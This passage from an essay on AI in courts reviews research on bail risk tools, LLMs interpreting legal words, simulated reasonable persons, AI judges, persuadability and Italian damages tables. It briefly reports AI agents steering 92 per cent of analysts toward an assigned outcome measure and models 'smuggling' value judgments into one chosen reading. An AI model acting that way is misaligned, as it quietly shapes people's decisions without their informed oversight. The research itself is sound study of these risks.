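The most favourable comparison for machines comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. In the simulations, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe them, the model's release decisions could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, which suggests that much of the variation in their decisions was noise.

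The PSA did worse in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimated that following its recommendations in every case would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. They found no clear difference in how often the judge and the tool wrongly released people. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if imposing bail needlessly was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone wrongly. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. Even who decides more accurately therefore depends partly on a constitutive choice about how to weigh the two errors.

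Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a now outdated language model, which was harsher than the judge too. They instructed it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define "too high". The model therefore had to choose a threshold as well as estimate the risks, and either could have made it harsher.

Judges are sometimes harsher than risk tools and sometimes more lenient. In four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues found that judges who had not seen the PSA went against its recommendation by setting cash bail in 53 per cent of cases and by releasing defendants in 5 per cent. A claim that a tool is more lenient or more accurate than judges therefore needs to specify which judges.

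### What judges do with a score

The Dane County study, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), was a randomised trial of advice to a human decision-maker. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the PSA only in even-numbered cases. In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, about 40 per cent of the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing it and 69.9 per cent without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate.

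Algorithmic advice had a larger effect on sentencing in Virginia, but apparently no more benefit. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

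One explanation is that judges overrule the tools badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that it lacked. This is some of the best evidence for delegating the estimate of risk, but a court that delegated it for every judge would lose the best judges' corrections.

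However, a judge may override a recommendation without disagreeing about the risk. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges they studied departed from the recommendations partly because those judges had other objectives. The review adds that departures were associated with defendants' age, marital status and employment, usually toward leniency, and that Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Some of these departures may reflect a defensible view about punishment, while others look like bias. Delegating only the forecast would not remove either kind, because the judge would still choose the sentence.

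Elections offer a clearer case of a moving threshold. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. A judge's election does not make defendants more dangerous, so the judges had presumably become less willing to risk a release that voters might hold against them.

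Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most and find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily, although a score is easier to disregard than a drafted judgment.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A judge who detains a defendant does not learn whether that person would have returned to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns from.

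Court records can leave wide uncertainty about how many defendants would miss court if all were released. In the bail cases described in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 15 per cent of them missed court. Judges set bail for the other 31 per cent, and fewer than half of them got out, so about 17 per cent of all defendants stayed in jail, where they could not miss a court date. Overall, 13 per cent of defendants missed court. If judges had released the jailed defendants too, the rate would have stayed at 13 per cent if none of them missed court and risen to about 30 per cent if all of them did. The records alone don't show where in that range it would have been.

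Suppose that a judge detains a man because he said at the hearing that he would leave the country, but the database records only his age and convictions. Released defendants with the same age and convictions are then less likely to flee than he was. A model trained on them will underestimate the risk of people like him, and testing it on released defendants will not reveal the mistake.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, measured how much the missing outcomes matter, using 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. They trained three types of model to predict missed court dates and tried five ways of dealing with jailed defendants:

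- assume that all of them would have come to court;
- assume that none of them would have;
- leave them out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants.

Each method relies on an unverifiable assumption. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Steging and Zbiegień add that a defendant cannot easily contest an invented outcome, since no one can prove what would have happened after a release that never took place.

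Whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court is still a question of information, even though no one can observe the answer. But courts usually justify delegation by a low error rate, and here part of the error rate is unknown. When developers choose an assumption about what jailed defendants would have done, they also decide who bears the risk that it is wrong. If they assume that every jailed defendant would have fled, future defendants who resemble those jailed will get higher risk scores because earlier judges chose detention.

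Researchers have two partial remedies. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and another releases 70 per cent of a similar group, the lenient judge's extra releases show how some of the defendants the strict judge would have detained behave once released. This does not help with people whom even the most lenient judge detains, so the researchers had to simulate their outcomes under different assumptions.

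A randomised trial can measure a change in errors without measuring their total. Suppose that 60 per cent of defendants in one group go free and come back, and 57 per cent in the other. Random assignment makes the share who would come back if released about equal in both groups. The judge must therefore have needlessly restricted about three percentage points more of the defendants in the second group, though nobody can identify them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the judge with and without advice. They could calculate only a range for the tool deciding alone, which they never put into practice.

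Current AI systems can overlook how past decisions shaped the data when they build a risk model themselves. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, the newer models handled it properly in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses. They almost always handled it properly when the prompt described how the decisions affected outcomes. The study used no court data, but the same mistake would distort a bail tool.

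### Choosing what to predict

Someone has to decide which risks matter before anyone can estimate them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues note that under New York's bail law judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, while judges in Arizona and Iowa also consider the risk of new crime. No data could show which states are right. Once the legislature has chosen an outcome, forecasting it is a question of information.

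Developers then need an outcome they can count, so they usually measure "new crime" by new arrests or convictions. But the police never hear of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where they patrol. A tool can therefore predict arrests well and still give a poor picture of who commits crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

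The usual forecast may also estimate the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge also needs to know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues distinguish four types of defendant. "Safe" defendants would avoid rearrest with or without bail, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if released without bail, and "backlash" defendants only if bail were set, for example because they lost a job while in jail. A perfect risk score would be equally high for preventable and hopeless defendants, though bail prevents rearrest only for the preventable ones. When Imai and colleagues applied this scheme to the Utah trial, they found that whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how bad one considers bail, new crime and needless harshness to be.

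Developers can end up making these choices in place of lawmakers, and machines in place of developers. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which researchers instructed each analyst's AI agent to favour a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92 per cent of the expert analysts chose the measure their agent favoured. A court that delegates a forecast should therefore decide for itself which outcome is to be predicted, or check that the legislature has done so.

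### Presumptions and bare statistics

Findings about the past can also depend on more than *p*. A legal presumption requires a court to treat something as true, either permanently or until someone disproves it. English law conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, so a nine-year-old who steals is not guilty even if a perfect record of her thoughts shows that she understood what she was doing. Other rules keep relevant evidence out of court. If the joiner privately admitted the forty nights to his solicitor while seeking legal advice, the judge normally may not use the admission, even though it would improve the estimate. An AI fact-finder could follow such rules and estimate the probability from admissible evidence alone, but someone with authority had to make the rules.

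A harder problem arises when all the evidence is statistical. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, above the civil threshold, yet most people think he should win. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

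One explanation is that the evidence has no connection with what this spectator did. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal link to the act. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the evidence should be "sensitive", meaning it would probably have been different if the claim were false. The neighbour's phone recordings are sensitive, because they would not have picked up the planer if it had been silent. A statistic showing that most joiners with a large order work late would be the same even if this joiner had gone home at six.

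A court that refuses to use the statistic makes more mistakes if rulings for the spectators are wrong slightly more often than rulings against them. Courts also rely on DNA evidence, whose strength is a matter of probability. Defenders of sensitivity can answer that a DNA profile would probably not have matched if someone else had left the sample, but they still have to explain why sensitivity is worth the extra errors. Enoch and colleagues base their explanation on incentives. If a spectator will lose in court whether or not he pays, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

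An AI fact-finder would therefore have to give the court more than a probability. A model that reported 0.7 for the forty nights might have based most of that figure on the habits of other joiners. The court would need to know how much came from the diary and recordings, and a rule could require the system to exclude those habits. Such a rule would not require a human fact-finder, although some critics think a juror's doubt has value in itself.

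Risk scores fail the sensitivity test, because a defendant's score would be the same whether or not she had bought a ticket out of the country. A court that detains her on the score alone relies on how other people with similar records behaved.

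## What the law means

The judge in the workshop case may be able to find out when "night" begins, or may have to decide it. That depends partly on whether Dworkin was right that the law nearly always contains an answer. This old dispute now matters in practice because some judges have begun asking language models what words mean.

### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. A child was hurt on the cap, and Snell's insurer refused to pay. They disputed whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, did not decide that question. It ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

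By then Judge Kevin Newsom had spent hours on the word "landscaping," and he wrote a separate opinion about the experience. The dictionaries hadn't given him a clear test. A definition limited to natural features would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one limited to decoration would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done himself and considered landscaping. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why.

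A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. The answer covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes" and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google Bard's answer was more equivocal. Newsom at first thought the idea ludicrous but ended at "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

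His main argument relies on a rule, followed by many American judges, that words in a legal text have their everyday meaning unless the text signals a technical one. Developers train language models on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, so a model's predictions are some evidence of how people talk.

The Eleventh Circuit decided *United States v. Deleon* in September 2024. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" a victim. Judge Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He asked ChatGPT and Claude what it meant, and was alarmed when Claude worded its answer differently the second time. He then asked three models the same question ten times each. The answers shared a common core, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative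 AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, and Newsom compared the small variations to those among human speakers. Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) notes that he wanted judges to keep using dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Newsom concluded that pointing a gun at someone is not physical restraint in the ordinary sense, but he voted to uphold the longer sentence. Two earlier decisions of his court had held that a gun can restrain a victim without contact, and they bound him even though he thought them wrong. His colleague Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five other appeals courts that read the phrase more narrowly and four that read it broadly. The same national guideline can therefore lengthen a robber's sentence in one part of the country but not in another.

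### Usage, and the rule that makes it count

How people use the word "landscaping" is an epistemic question, because no ruling in Snell's case could change how speakers already used it. A model can be wrong about that usage, and a good survey could reveal the error. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) notes that Chief Justice John Roberts said at a Supreme Court hearing that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle what a statute means.

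No poll could establish that ordinary usage should govern the case. A court could look instead to the drafters' intentions or the rule's purpose, and choosing between these methods is constitutive. Newsom addressed his proposal to judges who had already chosen ordinary meaning. In Snell's case he didn't need to choose, because Alabama law already favoured ordinary meaning in insurance contracts, much as the law gives a trial judge a standard of proof. In Deleon's case precedent overrode ordinary usage, so even a perfect model of English would have led to the wrong prison sentence.

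Even where usage does govern, a survey may produce a spread of answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 residents of the joiner's town say that night begins at nine, 25 say ten and 35 say eleven. One judge might choose nine because it is the most common answer, another might choose ten because it is the median, and a third might choose eleven because she thinks nobody should be punished without clear warning. All three would be using the same complete information about usage. They might also disagree about whose usage matters, since residents may have meant something different by "night" when the council wrote the condition.

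Pruss and Allen (*Against AI Jurisprudence*, 2025) object to "empirical judging", their term for the hope that a model's evidence about usage will leave less room for a judge's subjective choices. They argue that the method draws attention to the discretionary decisions needed to infer an ordinary meaning, and that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what ought to happen. They also deny that crowdsourcing the meaning of law is democratically legitimate. On their view, even a model that captured popular understanding perfectly would give legal force to opinions that nobody had authorised as a source of law.

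The point about legitimacy is weaker when a legislature or higher court has told judges to follow ordinary usage, because the authority then comes from that instruction and the model supplies evidence, as a dictionary does. The point is stronger when a judge adopts a model's answer to the whole dispute. Newsom came to make a similar distinction. In his first opinion he admitted that asking about the trampoline directly might have been a mistake, and he later told a panel at Harvard Law School that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT to answer the question presented in the case.

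### Where the judgment goes

Coan and Surden (2024) propose a "law of conservation of judgment" in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*. They argue that when a judge asks a model to interpret the Constitution, the moral and political choices remain but move into the selection of a model, the wording of the question and the instructions about method.

One of their examples is the Third Amendment, which forbids quartering a soldier in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude said yes, because the amendment protects homeowners from being forced to house government officials in general. ChatGPT's reading follows the amendment's text and Claude's follows its purpose, and neither is plainly wrong. A judge who consulted only one of the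 systems would have seen no sign of the other reading.

Coan and Surden also had both systems decide the Supreme Court's recent cases on abortion and affirmative action. With no instructions about method, both followed existing precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal "living constitutionalists", who think that the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to apply originalism, which holds that the meaning was fixed at adoption, both overruled the precedents. When Coan and Surden responded to the initial answers with standard counterarguments, both systems changed their answers every time.

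The last result concerns systems from 2024, and newer ones may change their answers less readily when challenged. The stronger part of the argument is that even a flawless system would give different answers when instructed to use different methods, so somebody would have to choose the instructions. That choice need not be made afresh in every case. If a supreme court publicly adopted one method for all courts, working out what that method implies in a particular case would be much closer to a question of information. Coan and Surden themselves think AI might eventually help with routine constitutional questions that precedent clearly answers, provided that courts are careful about which questions they treat as routine.

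The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five leading systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025. In 158,388 decisions, the systems advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and compensating the other side in full. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a breach is acceptable. The experiment tested advice to a party rather than rulings, but a court that bought one of these systems might adopt a position in that argument without any judge having considered it.

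### Simulating the reasonable person

The defenders reply that judges already rely on guesses about ordinary people, and that these guesses are hard to check. Arbel's example is a lawsuit over a television advertisement that appeared to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge ruled in 1999 that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement for a real offer. Arbel asks how a judge alone in chambers could know what the teenagers watching it thought.

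Arbel's method treats each session with a model as a separate experimental subject. A session opened through a programming interface retains nothing from other sessions, so a researcher can randomly assign different versions of a story to thousands of sessions, and the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Arbel used this method to repeat three published studies of lay people, with about 10,000 simulated judgments.

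The models reproduced several patterns that one would not expect from reading a law textbook. When judging whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. They treated a lie about the essential nature of a transaction as more damaging to consent than a lie about another important matter. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, overstating some effects and understating others. For the workshop, such a model might correctly predict that neighbours care more about when the noise occurs than how loud it is, but poorly estimate how much noise they would tolerate.

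Arbel's comparisons partly answer, for the three subjects he tested, the doubt in *Generative Misinterpretation* about whether such methods measure the right thing. The article gives the example of surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about the surface temperature of the sun, which would be useless however carefully researchers did it. But when the question is what ordinary people think, researchers can ask them and compare their answers with the model's.

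The law's "reasonable person" may not be an average person. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand considered tugboats that had gone to sea without radios, as most tugs then did. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common practice is never strictly the measure of it, and he held the owners liable. A perfect simulation of tugboat captains would have predicted the common practice but not the ruling. Arbel leaves room for such cases by comparing his tool to a dictionary. A judge may depart from the lay view, but the departure is then visible and has to be justified.

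### A formalist on the bench

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) also compared a model with judges, by repeating on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other scholars had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

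The judges responded to sympathy, which should have made no legal difference, but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, but none worked. They called GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

Their follow-up compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University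 of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

The two experiments support different conclusions. If a rule requires applying the law of the place of the accident, there is a right answer, and a perfect score is good evidence that the model could be trusted with such questions. The war crimes appeal had no established right answer. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes with amusement, Posner and Saran nevertheless inferred that GPT-4o was the worse judge. They reasoned that the model had decided like the students, and that students are presumably worse judges than professionals. They thus treated the professionals' behaviour as the standard. Someone who thinks that sympathy for a war criminal should not affect an appeal could conclude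 from the same data that the students and the model did better.

Posner and Saran defend the judges by arguing that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. That may be a strength, but the experiment cannot show that it is. It measured how closely a model's rulings resembled judges' rulings, and similarity shows accuracy only where there is a right answer and judges usually find it.

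Posner added in the lecture that models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, which may not be their real reasons. *JusticeAxis*, a benchmark published in October 2026, addresses both rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion. Testing the balance between them requires first deciding how far a judge ought to bend a rule, which data about models can't settle.

### Guide dogs and parrots

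The words of an everyday rule can also conflict with its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, introduced to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A customer with an unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose. A blind customer with a quiet guide dog violates only the text, and a customer with a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. The study also used a ban on vehicles in a park, like the rule in Strang's ambulance example.

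Nunes and colleagues compared 115 people with four models from 2024. Some of the stories were new, and the researchers published them only after collecting the models' answers, so the models could not have memorised how people responded. Text and purpose affected both people's and models' answers. Both groups gave slightly less weight to the text in the new stories, which the researchers had not expected.

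In a second round, they tested four newer, smaller models, reworded the instructions and reversed the answer scale. These changes had some effect, but the models' answers still correlated closely with average human answers, with a median correlation of about 0.91 and a minimum of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The August 2026 version of the study covers 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning usually made no detectable difference, although it led Claude Sonnet 5 to give somewhat more weight to purpose.

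This is good evidence that the models can apply a rule as lay people do, and that this ability doesn't depend on one particular prompt. When the rule's text and purpose agree, it is also evidence of accuracy. The guide dog case is harder because the two conflict. If the law requires judges to follow the text, the customer broke the rule even if most people think otherwise, and a model that matches public opinion gets the case wrong.

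An official exam makes a similar division between knowledge and judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam Poland uses to select members of the chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key. None passed the other written part, which required a judgment on a set of facts. The examiners criticized, among other things, wrong citations and weak argument. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Even with stronger models, human examiners would still have to decide what counts as a good judgment.

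### Contracts with a missing term

Contract law comes closest to having a standard for checking interpretations, because most lawyers agree that its aim is to give the parties what they intended. Lawyers distinguish interpretation, which means reading what the parties wrote, from construction, which means supplying what they left out. Many scholars fear that judges who supply missing terms are writing their own preferences into the contract.

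In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how much of a missing term a reader can recover from the rest of the contract. They took real agreements, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute the clause would have settled. Readers chose among four possible outcomes. In one case, a rapper's show was cancelled after he slipped and fell, and readers had to decide whether the agency that booked it was still owed its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless it had been grossly negligent.

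Lay readers chose correctly about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing. Practising lawyers scored 59 per cent and the language models 88 per cent. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. About two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about how such deals work and a third from the wording of the particular contract. They were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right about 60 per cent of the time, which still beat every human group. However, they consistently failed in one of the three main scenarios, a dispute over surplus bottles for a tea company.

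The experiment shows that some questions that look constitutive are epistemic. If two companies agreed on a term but failed to write it down, there is still a fact about what they agreed, and by August 2026 models could recover such facts better than lawyers. Critics of the earlier work had argued that no experiment could show whether a model's reading was correct. Hiding a known clause partly answers them, but the rest of the document may contain traces of that clause, such as a cross-reference, that would be absent if the parties had never written it.

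Arbel and Hoffman also say that the method reveals little when the parties disagreed, when they wanted no court to fill the gap, or when the law requires the judge to decide what would be fair. If one side wanted to insure the goods and the other refused, and they signed without mentioning insurance, they had no shared intention to recover. A model asked to fill the gap would still produce a term, perhaps the one that most companies use, but that would only show what other companies do.

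Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties could name a model in advance through a "choice of model" clause. Consent is one source of authority, so if two companies agreed to be bound by a model's answer, that answer would have an authority that accuracy alone could not give it. When a contract has no such clause, Arbel and Hoffman treat the model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side may contest.

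### Rewording the question and changing the lawyer

Models did well on hidden clauses and restaurant rules, but other research has found their answers unstable. Carissa Chen presented some of this research at the Harvard panel, apparently held in September 2025. She asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal words, in more than 800,000 queries. Answers changed over months, and irrelevant remarks could alter them. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Arbel and Hoffman cite a similar finding by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model.

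Newsom's comparison with human speech does not cover this kind of variation, because his models used different words for roughly the same meaning. If an irrelevant remark changes the answer from yes to no, the judge learns more about the effect of the prompt than about the meaning of the word. Nunes and colleagues found much more stability, but they asked about violations of simple rules and averaged many answers. A court would have to test its chosen system on the type of question it planned to ask, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

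Some changes of mind are desirable, since a judge who ignores the parties' arguments gives them no real hearing. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the outcome depends on who argues each side. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had split the judges, assuming that competent lawyers could reasonably favour either side. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers assigned these advocates to sides at random, and twenty model set-ups acted as judge.

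Because each advocate argued the stronger and the weaker side equally often on average, the merits should cancel out, and a judge unaffected by advocacy would let each advocate win half the time. For a pair of advocates who meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, the distance from an even split. A score of 0.5 means that the same advocate always wins.

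All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some degree, with the strongest advocate beating the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. For the large commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the range was about 66 to 79 per cent. A low score can mean that a judge cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, rather than that it resists persuasion. The lowest score came from a small model, GPT-5-nano, on its minimal reasoning setting.

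The figures show that the ruling in a hard case may depend heavily on which side could afford the better advocate, or the better AI system to write its arguments. If both outcomes are within *S*, complete information about the law would not remove that influence. The figures are not error rates, since the cases were chosen for their lack of an agreed answer. No human judges took part, so the figures also do not show that models are easier to sway than people.

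### When several meanings are open

A model can also give a consistent answer to a question that has several legitimate ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations and the model returns one, bypassing the argument people would normally have about it. The term covers vague words, such as "tall", as well as words with distinct senses. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue, leaving the chatbot to decide much of what the phrase covered.

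In the symbols used earlier, *S* has several members and the model outputs one of them as if it were *t*. Suppose the workshop judge asks when night begins and the model outputs "11 p.m." The judge may take this for a fact about English and never consider 9 or 10 p.m., although either would have been lawful and given the neighbour more sleep. The answer may also rest on a value judgment, perhaps that businesses should be free to work late, which the judge would have rejected if it had been stated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling".

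Judges, like AI models, settle on one meaning for an ambiguous law, and they have to, because people need to know what the law requires of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences between the two. One model may answer the same question for a great many users, so its tendencies spread widely. People also tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, where they might treat a colleague's as the start of a discussion. And when a court chooses a meaning, an identifiable person gives reasons that the loser can challenge on appeal, while a model's choice usually comes with no such procedure. If a judge adopted the model's reading in a reasoned judgment, the loser could appeal, but the reasons might conceal how the choice was made.

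The judge could avoid part of the problem by asking instead for every reading that the text and precedents permit, with the best argument for each, and then choosing among them. This would follow Kelsen's division of labour between scholar and official. The list would need checking, since a missing reading is harder to notice than a bad one.

Chen suggests that if many models give the same answer under many different prompts, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the word probably has a settled meaning in that case. If the answers differ, Chen would have a human look more closely. Relying on agreement is riskier than relying on disagreement, because models can agree on a case that divides human readers. In the first round of the restaurant-rule study, the answers of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied only about half as much as people's did, even after the researchers had adjusted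 the models' settings to match human variation.

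## Sentences, damages and other discretionary choices

After a judge has settled the facts and the meaning of the law, several lawful outcomes often remain. English law allows up to seven years in prison for theft and sets no minimum, so a judge who knows all the facts about a shoplifter still has to choose between a fine, a community order and a prison term, and decide how long any prison term should be. A judge who awards damages for pain has to choose a sum even though pain has no market price. In a custody dispute between two good parents, the judge could give the father alternate weekends with the child, or Wednesday nights as well. When a newspaper wants to publish a politician's medical history, the judge has to weigh the newspaper's freedom of expression against the politician's privacy, and the law may permit either result.

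Information helps with all of these choices. A psychologist might report that the child sleeps badly after midweek moves, which counts against choosing Wednesdays. But even with all the available information, the permitted set *S* usually has several members, so the questions are constitutive. Courts still answer some such questions almost mechanically, because someone with authority has already made the choice for a whole class of cases.

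### Turning a choice into a table

Suppose an authority publishes a rule *f* that assigns one award, *f*(*x*), to every combination of listed facts *x*, such as the victim's age and the severity of the injury. Before publication, a judge could choose any award in *S*. Afterwards, the correct answer is *t* = *f*(*x*), and an appeal court can correct a judge who awards anything else by mistake. The judge then only has to find *x*, which is a question of information.

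A precedent can have a similar effect. If a supreme court rules that newspapers may report a politician's illness only when it affects the politician's work, later judges no longer have to weigh privacy against free expression from the beginning. They mainly have to find out whether the illness affects the politician's work.

Italian courts have used tables to set personal injury damages for decades. The Milan tables, drawn up by an Observatory at the Court of Milan, list standard sums for the non-financial harm an injury causes, and judges use them throughout the country. According to the Tribunale di Milano, the drafters raised every 2021 amount by 16.2268 per cent for the 2024 edition to match inflation. Anyone with the official price index could have calculated that increase, but the original amounts could not have come from any index.

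For a long time, no statute backed the tables. The legislature provided for a national table in 2005 but took twenty years to produce one. Tables made by courts, chiefly in Milan and Rome, filled the gap, according to the reinsurer Gen Re. In 2011 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, recognised the Milan tables as a general measure of fair compensation, according to Insurance Trade. The ruling gave the highest court's backing to figures that a judge in Palermo could previously treat only as a suggestion from colleagues in Milan.

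The national table came into force in March 2025. The decree, which ACI reproduces, covers serious injuries from traffic accidents and medical treatment. According to the Governo italiano (2024), the drafters had to take account of criteria that settled case law considered fair, but the reform also aimed to contain costs for insurers and consumers. In slides for lawyers in Turin, Bona (2025) quotes the ministry as explaining that it set the multiplier for severe injuries with the insurance market in mind, to avoid "explosive" increases in compensation. Medical evidence can't determine how much compensation an injured person should give up to keep car insurance cheap. The government made that choice, and people who disagree with it know who is responsible.

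Italy had two tables for calculating compensation when a trial judge, who had to compensate a serious permanent injury, asked which one applied. The judge noted that the tables lead to markedly different sums at 35 per cent disability (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). A computer could look up both sums, but that would not show which table governs the case.

### The cellist's fingers

The figures in this example are invented. In a country without a table, ten judges read the same file about a forty-year-old who has permanently lost the use of two fingers. Their awards, in thousands of euros, are 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 34, 38 and 40, an average of €28,000. All ten are lawful. A ministry with the power to do so then publishes this table:

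| Permanent disability | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €11,000 | €10,000 | €9,000 |
| 10% | €31,000 | €28,000 | €25,000 |
| 15% | €57,000 | €51,000 | €45,000 |

A judge who gives reasons may add up to 25 per cent for "exceptional personal consequences".

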